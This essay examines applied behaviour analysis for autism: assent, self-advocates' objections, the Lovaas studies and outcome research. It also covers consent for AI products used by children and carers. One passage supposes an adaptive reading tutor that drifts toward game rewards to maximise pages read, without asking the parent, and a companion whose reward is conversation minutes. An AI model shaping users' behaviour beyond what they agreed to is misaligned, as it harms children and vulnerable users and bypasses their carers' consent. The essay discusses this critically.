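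*Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* holds that assent is always applicable, and lists signs to look for in a child who doesn't speak. Moving towards the teacher or the materials suggests willingness. Trying to leave, or having to be forced into the room, suggests unwillingness. In toilet training, according to *Before the Potty Party*, a child might signal willingness by walking into the bathroom unprompted, or answer by sticking a happy or sad face on a picture of it. Staff need to decide in advance which signs to look for in each child and how they will respond.

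Morris, Detrick and Peterson (2021), in *Participant assent in behavior analytic research*, searched for behaviour-analytic articles that used the word "assent". Of 187 articles, only 28 (15 per cent) described their assent procedure in detail. The share among all articles is presumably lower, because the search left out those that never mention assent. Researchers may obtain assent more often than they report it. In a later survey, which the digest site Behaviorist Book Club summarises, almost all of them said they obtain assent, but fewer than half said they describe it in print. Medicine has a similar problem. *Why children's research assent matters* cites parents' reports that up to a third of school-aged children had no part in the decision to enter a randomised trial.

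A person's silence doesn't establish assent, especially if they are a child whom adults have trained to comply. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network of Greater Boston's *First-Hand Perspectives on Behavioral Interventions for Autistic People* draws on ten autistic or otherwise disabled volunteers who had experience of various behavioural treatments, including ABA. Some had learned as children to comply without question, and found it harder to say "no" as adults, even in dangerous situations. Ten volunteers can't show how common this is, but behaviour analysts' own theory predicts it, since a refusal that never works should become less frequent through extinction.

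There is also a serious case against stopping whenever a child objects. *Assent in Applied Behavior Analysis* criticises "assent-based ABA" because a child may be unable to weigh the benefits and risks of what she is refusing, and honouring every refusal would deprive her of chances to learn. According to *Children and bioethics*, doctors may sometimes be obliged to treat a young child who objects, whereas researchers may override an objection only in exceptional circumstances, such as when a study offers an important direct benefit that the child cannot get elsewhere. The case for overriding a refusal is convincing for a blood test or for teaching a child to stop at the kerb, but much less so for an instruction like "touch the cup", which can wait ten minutes.

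### A turned head

Suppose the boy who is learning "touch the cup" has twenty trials on a Tuesday and turns his head away in nine of them.

When a boy turns away during a lesson, his teacher counts it as withdrawn assent. She puts away the cup they were using and lets him choose between a puzzle, a rest and another try. Over the next two days she notices that he mostly turns away after the tenth trial, so she shortens the lessons. By Friday he turns away only once. Beadle and Tirella recommend this approach in *Defining and applying assent and assent withdrawal procedures* (2023), a presentation that treats "escape behaviour" as feedback on the teaching. They cite earlier work in which such behaviour fell to zero instances a month while the children kept gaining skills.

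Now suppose a different teacher sees the same behaviour that Tuesday. She records nine instances of escape behaviour and correctly reasons that turning away gets the boy out of a task and that the relief reinforces it. To stop this from working, she keeps the cup in front of him when he turns away, repeats the instruction and guides his hand, and she gives him his toy only when he is facing her. By Friday he turns away only once.

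The two teachers' graphs are identical, even though the first boy has less to refuse and the second has learned that refusing is useless. To tell which has happened, someone would have to give the boy a real alternative, such as an open play corner, and see whether he still comes to the table.

One person can move from the first interpretation to the second without noticing. *Overcoming hurdles to intervention studies with autistic children with profound communication difficulties* advises researchers to treat crying, shouting and similar behaviour as "acts of meaning" rather than as a problem for the team. It also reports that a break, a toy, a video, a treat or some praise was often "enough to end the behaviour" and let the session go on. A break responds to what the child seems to be communicating, but a treat may work just because the child wants it more than he wants to stop.

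### Parents, carers and others who sign up for AI

A parent who gives a child an AI tutor, a talking toy or a companion chatbot also gives proxy consent, but the legal rules on that consent mostly concern data. Under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a company whose online service is directed at children under 13, or that knows a user is under 13, generally needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects the child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, tightened its rule in 2025 to require separate consent for disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The commission does not regard training AI as integral. In the European Union, where a company relies on consent to process data, the General Data Protection Regulation lets children consent for themselves from 16, and member states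 may lower that age to 13. The age for consenting to research in Europe ranges from 14 to 18, according to *Why children's research assent matters*, so a teenager may be old enough to accept an app's data policy but too young to consent to a study of the same app.

These rules let a parent decide whether a company may record how long her son looks at a screen. They do not ask her whether the product may use that record to keep him looking. (Newer laws on manipulative AI do deal with influence on behaviour, mainly by prohibiting some kinds of it.)

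The carer of someone with dementia has an advantage over the parent of a small child. A daughter who sets up a talking companion for her father has known him all her life, so she can use substituted judgement, deciding as he would have. But the decision is harder if he always despised gadgets and now asks for this one every morning. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have given priority to the father's earlier values, and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser to his present experience. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the daughter to consider both. If the companion's reward signal is minutes of conversation, she also has to consider that the device may have reinforced his eagerness.

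The Federal Trade Commission's guidance lets a school consent to data collection on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. An employer has no authority to consent for its staff, and European data regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, because they may face consequences for refusing. The BACB code requires behaviour analysts to put the client's welfare first even when a school or another third party is paying. A software company's contract is usually with the buyer, who may not be the person whose behaviour the product shapes.

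Adults who accept terms of service are deciding for themselves, though usually with little information. When the researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join an invented social network, 98 per cent missed clauses in the terms, including one that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

| Who agrees | What they can know at the start | What they can notice later | What they are unlikely to find out |
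|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | The product's stated purpose and data policy | Time spent, new skills, tears when it goes off | Which rewards the system has settled on for this child |
| Carer | The person's earlier values and tastes | Whether she seems calm or upset | Whether she is content or has given up objecting |
| School | The seller's claims and average results | Scores and minutes for each class | How the system treats a pupil who is far from average |
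| Employer | The target and the price | Output | What staff give up to reach the target |
| Adult user | Whatever she reads before clicking | Her own habits and moods | The reward signal |

### Agreeing to something that will change

The BACB's rule about seeking consent again works because an analyst decides when to change a programme and can ask first. Adaptive software may change a little after every response, without anyone deciding that it should.

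Suppose a mother signs her six-year-old son up for a reading tutor. After each page it can offer praise, a sticker or a minute of a game, and its reward signal is the number of pages he reads. In the first week it offers each about a third of the time. He reads more when he expects the game, so by the eighth week it offers the game nine times out of ten. The company hasn't changed its code or its privacy notice. US law would require the company to ask her again if it made a material change to how it collects, uses or discloses her son's data, but the tutor is using the data as the company said it would. She may not mind that her son now reads in order to play, but she agreed to a tutor that would mostly praise him or give him stickers, and nobody has asked her about the change.

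Asking her to approve every adjustment would be impractical. She could instead agree to limits, such as a fixed reward signal, a list of permitted rewards and a cap on games, and get a monthly account of the rewards the tutor gave him. This is easy for a product with three rewards. A companion that writes its own messages has no such list, so the company could tell her only what the system is built to increase and how it behaved in tests with other children. If the company replaces the underlying model, the companion's manner may change overnight. Because the company decides when to make that change, it could ask for her consent again, as an analyst must.

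The boy's own assent is easier to overlook. *Enhancing computational thinking in early childhood* tested a learning app with children aged four to six. Research assistants used pictures to explain the study to each child, and no child had to continue after refusing, leaving the activity area or persistently losing interest. A child using an app at home may have nobody watching for those signs. If the boy turns away from the reading tutor, it detects only that he has stopped reading and offers a reward that has brought him back before.

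## What do autistic self-advocates object to, and what do behaviour analysts reply?

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), an American organisation run by autistic people, thinks nobody should use ABA. It gives its reasons in *For Whose Benefit?* (2021), a report based on studies of autism services and on what autistic people have written about them. Ari Ne'eman, who co-founded ASAN and now teaches health policy at Harvard, considers ABA "potentially harmful in any situation", as quoted in *Questioning the growing use of an autism therapy that may be ineffective* (Feldscher, 2026).

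Behaviour analysts used to reply that critics misunderstood the science or were describing bad practice. Some now concede much more. In *Speaking across the autism worldview divide* (Suckle, Chown and colleagues, 2025), two scholars of critical autism studies put eleven questions to two behaviour analysts, Jonathan Tarbox and Sneha Kohli Mathur. Critical autism studies is an autistic-led field that rejects the view of autism as a defect. One of the scholars, Nick Chown, had taken the 40-hour course for behaviour technicians to see what it taught. The analysts then asked nine questions of their own in *Listening with Humility* (Mathur, Tarbox and colleagues, 2026). Tarbox and Mathur are reformers, and they have no figures on how many of their colleagues agree with them.

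### Ethics as a luxury

Michelle Dawson, an autistic researcher in Montreal, made one of the earliest detailed criticisms in her 2004 essay "The Misbehaviour of Behaviourists". Canadian parents were then suing for public funding of ABA, and its supporters argued that autistic children had no future without it. Dawson thought this argument had excused behaviour analysts from the ethical scrutiny they would have faced with any other clients. *Why No Autistic Child Should Be in ABA* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2020) quotes her summary of their premise, "if autistic children must be treated ethically then they will be doomed".

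That is unfair to people like Montrose Wolf and James Holland, who raised ethical questions inside the field in the 1970s, but it does describe a common way of arguing. Lovaas justified his programme by the number of autistic children who ended up in institutions, and almost any therapy looks kind compared with an institution.

Cernius (2022), in an opinion article for Fortune, reports a typical reply: therapists have to follow a professional code, and hundreds of studies show that ABA reduces behaviour that families consider a problem. But the code used to be weak on the points Dawson cared about. According to *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*, the version in force until January 2022 mentioned dignity and respect only in connection with research and did not mention social validity. The current code makes compassion, dignity and respect a core principle. The studies show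 that a behaviour became less frequent, which does not answer Dawson's question about whether anyone should have tried to reduce it.

### Looking less autistic

ASAN objects mainly that ABA trains children to look less autistic and neglects their wellbeing. Under ASAN's ethical principles, therapists should not try to change a trait just because it is autistic or makes the person look different. ASAN also cites research that links masking, the hiding of autistic traits, to poor mental health and suicidal thoughts in autistic adults. This link does not show that ABA caused the distress, because hostile neighbours or colleagues may make people both mask more and feel worse.

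In "Quiet Hands", an essay first posted in 2011, Julia Bascom, who later became ASAN's executive director, describes how adults held her hands down in glue while she cried. She had also seen classrooms of children who had very little language but all knew to put their hands in their laps when they heard "quiet hands". Bascom used her hands to feel and to communicate, so keeping them still took away much more than a bad habit. She argues that people would have called this treatment abuse if she had not been autistic. Another autistic writer, quoted in Stimpunks' *Quiet Hands*, calls her hands "the key to helping me see the world".

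Autistic people call such movements stimming. In *Stimming, therapeutic for autistic people, deserves acceptance*, the researcher Steven Kapp compares it to the fidgeting everyone does and notes that therapists still teach "quiet hands".

Tarbox and Mathur mostly agree with the critics about stimming. They point out that the field's standard textbook lists 19 things to consider before choosing a behaviour to change, and that whether the behaviour is a symptom or unusual is not among them. They think practitioners target stimming anyway partly because Lovaas made normality a goal, and partly because many believed that a child who is stimming cannot pay attention. Autistic people often report that they attend better while they stim. A therapist can check this for a particular child by letting her flap her hands and seeing whether she still learns.

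The two analysts would let clients decide whether to mask. They describe a teenager about to start university who asked for help tolerating pizza so that he could go to parties without feeling disgusted. The example is persuasive because he chose the goal himself, but for the same reason it is little help with a four-year-old.

Tarbox and Mathur's harder example is a police officer who may see a white autistic man's movements as odd and a Black autistic man's as dangerous. They think some people may need to learn to hide such movements. Yet when parents worry that stimming will attract bullies, the same analysts say adults should change the bully. The two answers are consistent only because a school has some control over a bully, while a therapist has none over the police. ASAN's principles leave room for the police example too, since staying alive is a much better reason to hide movements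 than looking typical.

Behaviour analysts also reply that their work mainly teaches people new skills, and so widens their choices. According to Mathur and colleagues, Graber and Graber have proposed that analysts should add to what a person can do and stop removing behaviour that merely looks autistic. This would rule out training quiet hands but not eye contact, which an analyst can record as a new skill even if the child finds it painful. ASAN would also ask whether the skill serves one of the child's own goals.

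Elsa Suckle and Chown also criticise what therapists measure. If a therapist uses "quiet hands" and the child flaps less, the therapist records a success, but nobody measures what the child has lost if she needed the movement to stay calm.

### Learning to obey

Self-advocates fear that a child trained to comply will keep obeying as an adult, even when someone means to hurt her. Some of the Boston volunteers described something similar. ASAN also objects to therapists touching children when the task doesn't require it. A child whom adults handle all day has little reason to think she is allowed to object.

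ASAN gives an example of unequal treatment. A teacher tells a speaking child who swears that "we don't use words like that in class". When a non-speaking autistic child swears using a communication device, the teacher takes the device away, leaving the child unable to talk at all. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*, written by behaviour analysts, reports a similar double standard in their field, where practitioners may record an autistic client's "no" as non-compliance but treat anyone else's as self-advocacy.

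Tarbox and Mathur would drop compliance as a goal, except where someone's physical safety is at risk, and teach self-advocacy instead. ASAN makes nearly the same exception. It describes a boy called Marco who runs into the road on his way to school and does not want to learn to use the crossing. His teacher explains why he has to, helps him practise, and stops whenever he needs a break.

There is a case for teaching some compliance outside emergencies, because a girl who ignores every instruction may lose her place in an ordinary school and have fewer choices than before. This justifies teaching her to join in a lesson, but not teaching her that refusal never works. Ordinary practice may also differ from what reformers recommend. The 74, an education news site, reports that most therapists have given up Lovaas's punishments but still push for compliance in ways that many parents and autistic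 adults find controlling.

The claim that compliance training leads to abuse is based on personal accounts and learning theory. Both make it plausible, but they don't show how much more abuse people suffer after ABA than they would have without it. In a more recent statement, ASAN cites a New York Times investigation that found repeated physical abuse at a chain of ABA clinics. That is serious evidence about how the chain hired and supervised staff, but not about whether the children's training made them less able to resist.

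### Asking what a behaviour is for

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) argues that ABA is used to change what autistic people do without regard for why they do it. Thea, a volunteer in a report by ASAN of Greater Boston, had the same complaint about therapists and teachers who saw only behaviours to extinguish and ignored the thoughts and feelings behind them.

This misdescribes the method. Before treating self-injury or aggression, a behaviour analyst is supposed to find out what the behaviour achieves. In a functional analysis, she sets up several short situations and records which makes the behaviour more frequent. If a girl hits her head mainly during difficult tasks, and stops when the task is removed, the analyst infers that hitting is a way to escape. She can then teach the girl to ask for a break. The other usual explanations are that the behaviour gets attention or an object,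 or that it is "automatically" reinforced, meaning the act is its own reward.

Tarbox and Mathur admit that these four categories can be shallow. A boy may stim by flapping his hands because the noise is unbearable or because he is delighted. The label "automatically reinforced" is accurate in both cases, but he needs help only in the first. When a child acts to escape, they think the analyst should ask what she is doing to make him want to leave.

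In one of ASAN's examples, Joshua curls up and cries, and his therapist sends him to a doctor, who finds that he has severe headaches. A functional analysis might correctly find that crying gets him out of lessons. An analyst who stopped at that category would teach him to ask for a break, and he would still have the headaches. The Behavior Analyst Certification Board's code requires analysts to have reasonably likely medical causes investigated, but this only helps if the analyst suspects one.

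More than 80 per cent of certified analysts work mainly with autistic people, according to Suckle and colleagues, yet their certification board requires no specific training in autism. Suckle and Chown think this leads analysts to confuse tantrums with meltdowns, in which an autistic child is overwhelmed by noise, light or too much to think about. Many practitioners also believe that ABA cannot deal with emotions, although Skinner included thoughts and feelings in his account of behaviour in 1945. Tarbox and Mathur recommend recording signs of happiness and unhappiness in children who can't describe their feelings. If a procedure makes a child cry, they count that as evidence that the child finds it unacceptable.

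Behaviour analysts often reply to critics that self-injury needs treatment. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) agrees, and lists reducing self-harm among the legitimate goals for a service. The dispute is over whether ABA should provide the treatment. If a girl hits her head when a task upsets her, teaching her to ask for a break seems to satisfy most of ASAN's principles, since it gives her a way to communicate and changes the task. This is also standard ABA, but that label gives her parents little reason to refuse help she needs now.

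### Lovaas and the "feminine" boys

Many autistic people call ABA "autistic conversion therapy", comparing it to attempts to make gay people straight or to stop people being transgender. ASAN draws this comparison because ABA and conversion therapy both use rewards and punishments to change who a person is, and because Lovaas worked on both.

In 1974 Lovaas and George Rekers, a doctoral student at UCLA, published a study in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* of a four-year-old boy whom they called Kraig. He liked dolls and dressing up, and they recorded gestures such as a limp wrist. In the laboratory, the researchers told his mother through an earphone when to respond. She gave him attention when he played with "masculine" toys and ignored him when he chose "feminine" ones. At home he earned blue tokens for masculine behaviour and could exchange them for treats. He received red tokens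 for feminine behaviour, and these led to the loss of treats or a spanking from his father. Lovaas and Rekers hoped to spare him ridicule and to prevent him from growing up homosexual or transsexual.

According to NeuroClastic's *An Open Letter to the NYT*, Lovaas funded, supervised and collaborated on Rekers's work. The researchers reported success because Kraig, whose real name was Kirk Murphy, now behaved as they thought a boy should. Murphy grew up to be gay and killed himself in 2003, aged 38. His family blame the treatment. One death can't establish that the treatment was the cause, but his later life shows that the researchers had learned little from counting his gestures.

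Other behaviour analysts soon objected. In 1977 the same journal published criticisms by Robin Winkler, who had helped write "Be still, be quiet, be docile", and by a group that included Donald Baer, one of the field's founders. They asked why psychologists should enforce conventional ideas about boys and girls. In 2020 the journal published a formal expression of concern about the 1974 article. Dawson's complaint about double standards has force here, because prominent behaviour analysts questioned the correction of a boy's wrist movements within three years, while therapists went on correcting autistic boys' hand movements for decades.

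The parallel is close when the behaviour is harmless. In Kraig's case, as in many lessons in quiet hands, adults tried to eliminate harmless gestures, parents consented, and researchers counted the gestures to measure success. The reason was often the same too, since Lovaas's group also wanted to protect disabled children from ridicule. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy base their version of the comparison on coercion, so it doesn't depend on who invented each method.

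The parallel with conversion therapy depends on the goal of a lesson, and it is much weaker when rewards are used for other goals. Being gay does not prevent a child from speaking or using a toilet, and conversion therapists had nothing useful to teach. Learning to ask for water helps an autistic boy get a drink without making him any less autistic. The shared history is also weaker evidence than ASAN suggests, because ASAN credits Lovaas with inventing ABA, but Wolf and Risley were independently developing similar methods in Washington.

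In the 2025 exchange, Suckle and Chown asked how social validity, which Wolf had partly defined by what society wants, could be a safe test of autism interventions when society once wanted gay people cured. Tarbox and Mathur answered that analysts were always supposed to ask the client as well, but that the field had failed to do so and had asked parents instead. Tarbox and Mathur did not say whether they accept the comparison with conversion therapy.

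### Reform or replacement

Behaviour analysts' most common reply to all these objections is that practice has changed. ASAN accepts part of this, and acknowledged in slides for the National Academies that the field had moved away from physically violent aversives. The Association for Behavior Analysis International came out against electric shock in 2022, though a centre in Massachusetts was still using it then. But ASAN holds that "new ABA" still aims to make children seem less autistic, and that gentler methods can make the harm harder to see.

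An autistic writer went further in *Can ABA Therapy Affirm Neurodiversity?* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2024), a response to an article by Mathur, Tarbox and a colleague that had cited her work. She argued that ABA could affirm neurodiversity only by becoming something else. Suckle and Chown call this a "wrong-headed criticism". They argue that the principles of learning apply to everyone and do not require anybody to treat autism as a defect, though they think most current practice does treat it as one.

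Much of this disagreement is about what "ABA" means. Nobody can reform ABA if it means the project of making autistic children appear normal, but if it means arranging what comes before and after a behaviour, someone can use it to teach a child to say "stop". ASAN itself warns that a service's name is a poor guide to its quality, because some largely ethical services call themselves ABA to get insurance money. Conversely, Suckle and Chown know of providers that advertise their work as "neurodiversity-affirming" but have changed very little.

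The autistic scholar Patrick Dwyer, whom Suckle and colleagues quote, thinks reforming ABA would be easier than replacing it, because insurance laws favour ABA and so many people earn their living from it. The Board had 71,660 certificants in October 2024. *From Harm to Healing* (2025), by an autistic behaviour analyst, also prefers reform, and credits the online movement #ABAisAbuse with pushing the profession towards assent and a revised ethics code. It adds that reform slowed once the pressure eased. This is awkward for reformers, because it suggests that the changes they point to depended on people who were demanding abolition.

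### Who speaks for autistic people?

Some parents reply that self-advocates are nothing like their children. By one American estimate, about 27 per cent of autistic eight-year-olds have what researchers call profound autism, meaning they speak few or no words or have an IQ below 50. Few of them will ever write about their therapy. WHYY's *How a therapy once seen as a victory for autistic kids* reports that some parents took to ABA hoping for a normal life for their child, while others wanted only a manageable life at home. A mother whose son bites himself may feel that a campaigner with a university post is trying to take away the only help she has found.

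ASAN replies that its principles cover everyone, including people with intellectual disabilities and people who don't speak. It says that if someone cannot express her goals, her supporters should make their best guess from what she seems to need and want. That is reasonable, but ASAN's members and parents would both be guessing. The parent knows the child far better, though the members may understand better what it is like to be handled and corrected for being autistic.

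Ido Kedar, who is non-speaking and communicates by typing, wrote in *Ido in Autismland* (2012) that he had understood his ABA drills but could not make his body give the right answers. His teachers took the wrong answers as proof that he didn't understand. Kedar learned to communicate using a letter board held by a helper, a method many speech therapists reject because the helper may influence the message. He has since typed on a tablet without anyone holding it. His account cannot represent all non-speaking people, but it gives teachers a good reason not to treat drill scores as a measure of understanding.

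Other autistic people defend ABA. The best known is probably Kaelynn Partlow, who appeared in the Netflix series *Love on the Spectrum* and works with autistic children in South Carolina. She has a large following online, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity’s Bet on a Contentious Autism Therapy Hasn’t Paid* (2026), she tends to make people angry there.

Thinking Person's Guide to Autism attributes autistic people's defences of ABA to "internalized ableism", meaning that they have absorbed society's prejudice against them. That may be true of some, but applying it to all of them would rule out any autistic person's evidence in favour of ABA, while critics' memories still counted as evidence against it. Behaviour analysts made a similar mistake when they dismissed critics for not understanding the science.

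*From Harm to Healing* also questions the critics' standing. It argues that self-diagnosed people who speak online as autistic may drown out people with a formal diagnosis, but it doesn't estimate how many critics are self-diagnosed. A formal diagnosis is also hard to get as an adult, and it matters less here than whether the person had ABA. Anyone who had ABA as a child was almost certainly diagnosed at the time.

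Surveys could help, but so far they cover only some autistic people. Chazin and colleagues (2024) asked 226 autistic adults to rate common ABA goals and procedures, and Mathur and colleagues summarise the results.

| | Respondents favoured | Respondents opposed or ranked low |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Communication; self-advocacy, such as learning to say "stop" or "no" | More eye contact; less repetitive movement |
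| Procedures | Communication devices; allowing for sensory needs and emotional safety | Food and tokens as rewards; punishment systems for a whole class |

An overwhelming majority of respondents said that therapists should never teach the two goals at the top right, or should give them very low priority. The respondents were rating goals and may not have had ABA themselves. Mathur and colleagues do not report how they recruited them. They warn that some of the goals suit people who also have an intellectual disability, and those people's views may differ from the views of people who could complete the survey.

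Other evidence comes from smaller groups who chose to take part, such as the Boston volunteers. ASAN read what autistic people had already written, so it learned most from people able and motivated to write. In interviews Anderson published in 2022, adults who had been through ABA described lasting harm to their mental health and their sense of control over their bodies. They also reported benefits, and one called speech a gift. None of this shows what proportion of former clients regret the therapy. The survey does give analysts a strong reason to stop teaching eye contact by default, because supporters of the practice have no comparable evidence that autistic people want it.

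Both sides have interests to declare. ICDL, one of the two funders of ASAN's report, promotes DIRFloortime, a play-based rival to ABA. Tarbox works for an ABA provider as well as a university. The Autism Society (2023), which parents founded in 1965, takes a middle position. It campaigns to abolish aversives and otherwise gives families information to decide for themselves.

### Objections to AI in autism therapy

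Self-advocates have begun to apply their criticism to AI. In November 2026 the board of Autistics for Autistics, a Canadian group, published *Canada’s Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026), which it calls the first such statement by an autistic-led organisation. The statement describes children as young as three alone with an AI toy that plays with them or teaches them to smile, while the therapist watches on monitors in another room. The board believes clinics do this purely to save money, and that the practice deprives autistic children of the human company they need most.

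The statement names no product and cites no study of what happened to the children. The board acknowledges that some journals have reviewed such systems favourably, but asks researchers whether they support the systems for the sake of grants or publications. It values technology that helps autistic people find one another online, but objects to software that takes a person's place.

This objection differs from ASAN's. If a human therapist taught the same child to smile on command, the child would have company, but ASAN would still ask why she needed to smile. *For Whose Benefit?* suggests five questions for judging any service, including who sets the goals, who benefits most, and whether the service would be acceptable for someone who isn't autistic. A speech app that a non-speaking teenager chose for himself could do well on all three. The smiling lesson would do badly with or without the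 AI, unless the child had her own reason for wanting it.

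## Did the therapy deliver the outcomes it promised?

Ivar Lovaas's 1987 report of children who had "recovered" gave parents a reason to accept 40 hours of therapy a week. Later researchers found smaller gains, and reviewers still disagree about how much of those gains the therapy caused.

### Nineteen children at UCLA

Lovaas compared three groups of children. Nineteen had more than 40 hours a week of one-to-one teaching for two years or more. A control group of 19 had ten hours a week or less from the same project, and a second control group of 21, from a different study, had no treatment from his team. At about age seven, nine of the 19 intensively treated children had an IQ in the average range and had passed first grade in an ordinary class, compared with one of the 40 control children. The intensive group's mean IQ was 83, against 52 and 58 in the control groups.

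The children probably received more than forty hours of treatment a week. The Los Angeles Times' *UCLA Team Gets Results in Autism Treatment* described a regimen of 16 hours a day and quoted Lovaas as saying, "When we left, the parents took over." He also spoke openly about slapping children on the thigh or bottom when they did something wrong. The first control group did not get these aversives. In a small comparison within the project, Lovaas found that unwanted behaviour fell only a little until staff introduced the aversives, and then fell suddenly. Later programmes dropped the slaps, so their results are not a strict test of his treatment.

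Lovaas gave a child the intensive therapy if enough therapists were free, which staff judged before they met the family. He decided against random assignment because parents protested and he had ethical doubts. Two children went into the control group because they lived more than an hour's drive away. Lovaas argued that staffing was unrelated to a child's abilities, and the groups scored similarly on most measures at the start. But the intensively treated children were about six months younger when treatment began, and in groups of 19, a few children with better prospects could noticeably change the result.

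His measures of success were also open to doubt. A child who has learned to sit still and answer questions may score higher on an IQ test without understanding more. School placement depends partly on what parents and teachers will agree to, and Lovaas's staff had encouraged some families to conceal the diagnosis or change schools. Eric Schopler and two colleagues, who ran a rival programme in North Carolina, published a critique in 1989. In *Clarifying Comments on the Young Autism Study*, Lovaas, Smith and McEachin (1989) replied that the control groups were unbiased and that earlier research had suggested such progress was possible. The gap of 31 IQ points between the two groups in the same project is hard to explain by these flaws alone, but nobody can tell from this study how much they contributed.

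### Later trials of intensive therapy

Gernsbacher (2003), in *Is one style of autism early intervention "scientifically proven?"*, noted that critics had repeatedly raised the original study's lack of random assignment, and then examined a later trial that did assign children at random. Tristram Smith, Annette Groen and Jacqueline Wynn published that trial in 2000. They gave 15 children about 25 hours of therapy a week for a year, then gradually less, and gave the parents of 13 others a few months of training instead. The children in intensive therapy did better on tests of intelligence, language and schoolwork, but not on adaptive behaviour (everyday skills such as dressing and communicating) or behaviour problems.

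In 2005 Glen Sallows and Tamlynn Graupner published a randomised trial comparing the Lovaas model with a parent-directed version. What Works Clearinghouse (2010), the US Education Department's service for grading research, reviewed the data on 23 children and found no statistically significant advantage in communication. Across the two groups, 48 per cent of the children reached average scores and were managing in ordinary classes at age seven, which is very close to Lovaas's figure. Because both groups received intensive therapy, the trial can't show how many children would have done as well without it.

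A third study, *Early Intensive Behavioral Treatment* (Cohen, Amerine-Dickens and Smith, 2006), tested the method outside a university. It followed 21 treated children and 21 in local special education. After three years, six of the treated children were in ordinary classes without support and another 11 were there with support. Only one comparison child was mainly in an ordinary class. These results favour the therapy, but the parents had chosen which group their child joined.

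### How a result can be inflated

Suppose 40 autistic children take a test of everyday skills on which most people score between 85 and 115. The 20 who have had two years of therapy average 74, while the 20 who have had ordinary services average 65.

The gap is nine points. Researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, to compare it with results from other tests. The standard deviation here is 15, so the standardised mean difference is 0.6. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

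Suppose the testers know which children had therapy and unintentionally score them three points too high, which is detection bias. Suppose also that the parents who chose therapy tended to have children who already spoke a little, and that this head start added another three points. This is confounding, in which something other than the treatment differs between the groups and affects the outcome. The therapy itself then added only three points, and the true standardised difference is 0.2.

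Using testers who do not know who had the therapy can remove the first error. Random assignment removes the second on average, though chance can still leave small groups unequal. In a real study nobody knows how large either error is, so reviewers can't simply subtract six points. They usually have to give the study less weight or leave it out.

### What happens when reviewers combine the studies

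In *Intensive behavioural interventions based on applied behaviour analysis for young children*, Rodgers, Simmonds and colleagues (2021) obtained the original researchers' individual records on 491 children from ten studies instead of relying on published averages. The children were about three years old on average, and their programmes aimed for 15 to 40 hours a week. Half the studies tested versions of Lovaas's programme without aversives, and the others used some or all of the methods of naturalistic developmental behavioural interventions (NDBIs). The comparison children received ordinary local services or a mixture of approaches.

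| Advantage of intensive ABA | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 9 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 14) | 14 points (9 to 19) |
| Adaptive behaviour | 3 points (−2 to 8) | 7 points (2 to 12) |

An advantage of fourteen IQ points could mean that a child needs help with some lessons rather than most. But none of the ten studies assigned children at random, and in nine of them the testers knew which therapy the child had received. Rodgers and colleagues therefore concluded that bias could account for some or all of the advantage. The IQ figures are also less reliable because many children dropped out and because researchers used different tests for different children, sometimes starting with a test designed for infants and using a standard intelligence test later.

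The gains were also uneven. Children did better on one language test but not on another, and the few studies that measured the severity of autism found no clear difference. The only study that followed children for seven years found no significant advantage at any point, so it can't show whether larger early gains last.

In *Autism intervention meta-analysis of early childhood studies (Project AIM)*, Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues (2023) combined 252 controlled studies of every kind of non-drug intervention for autistic children under eight, with 13,304 participants in all. An earlier edition had found benefits from several approaches, including traditional behavioural therapy, when it counted every study regardless of quality. The 2023 edition removed the weaker evidence in stages. The table gives the effects that remained statistically significant at each stage, as standardised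 mean differences.

| Evidence the reviewers kept | Traditional behavioural interventions | NDBIs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials only | Social-emotional or challenging behaviour 0.58 | Adaptive behaviour 0.23; language 0.16; play 0.19; social communication 0.35; autism characteristics 0.38 |
| The same, without ratings by caregivers or teachers | None | Social communication 0.36; autism characteristics 0.44 |
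| The same, without measures at high risk of detection bias | None | Autism characteristics 0.30 |

Most of the effects lose statistical significance as the standard of evidence rises, but this does not prove that the therapies failed. Each stricter standard leaves fewer studies, and with less data a real effect can easily fall short of significance. The remaining NDBI estimates also do not shrink steadily. For social communication, the estimate hardly changes when ratings by caregivers and teachers are excluded.

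The second cut is the most debatable. Parents who have given up their evenings for a therapy want it to have worked, which may bias their ratings. But they also see the child at home and in public, which a tester doesn't. If a boy has stopped biting his sister, his mother is probably the best witness. Sandbank and colleagues describe the behavioural result as an improvement in how caregivers perceive challenging behaviour.

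The only remaining effect is on measures of how autistic a child appears. These measures include communication difficulties that a child might well want help with. They can also include harmless habits, and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network would not count losing them as a benefit.

A newer review, *Effectiveness and experiences of early intensive behavioral and naturalistic developmental behavior interventions* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), combined only randomised trials, 16 in total, and counted NDBIs as ABA. Children who had ABA did better on language (0.42), daily living skills (0.36), adaptive behaviour (0.31) and joint attention, or sharing interest in something with another person (0.27). The reviewers had moderate confidence in the language result and low confidence in the others. They also set out to measure cognitive ability, socialisation and the severity of autism, but don't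 list significant improvements in any of the three.

This is fairly good evidence that ABA, broadly defined, helps young children learn language, and weaker evidence that it improves everyday skills. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.31 is less than five points. A gain of that size may matter a good deal to a family, but it is far too small to make half of all treated children indistinguishable from their classmates.

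Early results in this field have also tended to shrink when trials are repeated. In 2010 Geraldine Dawson and colleagues published a randomised trial of the Early Start Denver Model, a naturalistic developmental behavioural intervention (NDBI) for toddlers, with 48 children. Over two years, the treated children gained about 18 IQ points and the others seven. In 2019 Sally Rogers and colleagues published a repeat of the trial with 118 children at three sites. They found no overall advantage in development or adaptive behaviour, though the treated children's language improved more at two of the sites.

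### Do more hours bring larger gains?

The belief that more therapy works better comes from Lovaas's comparison of 40 hours a week with ten. More hours cost families and insurers more money, and providers who bill by the hour have a financial interest in the belief.

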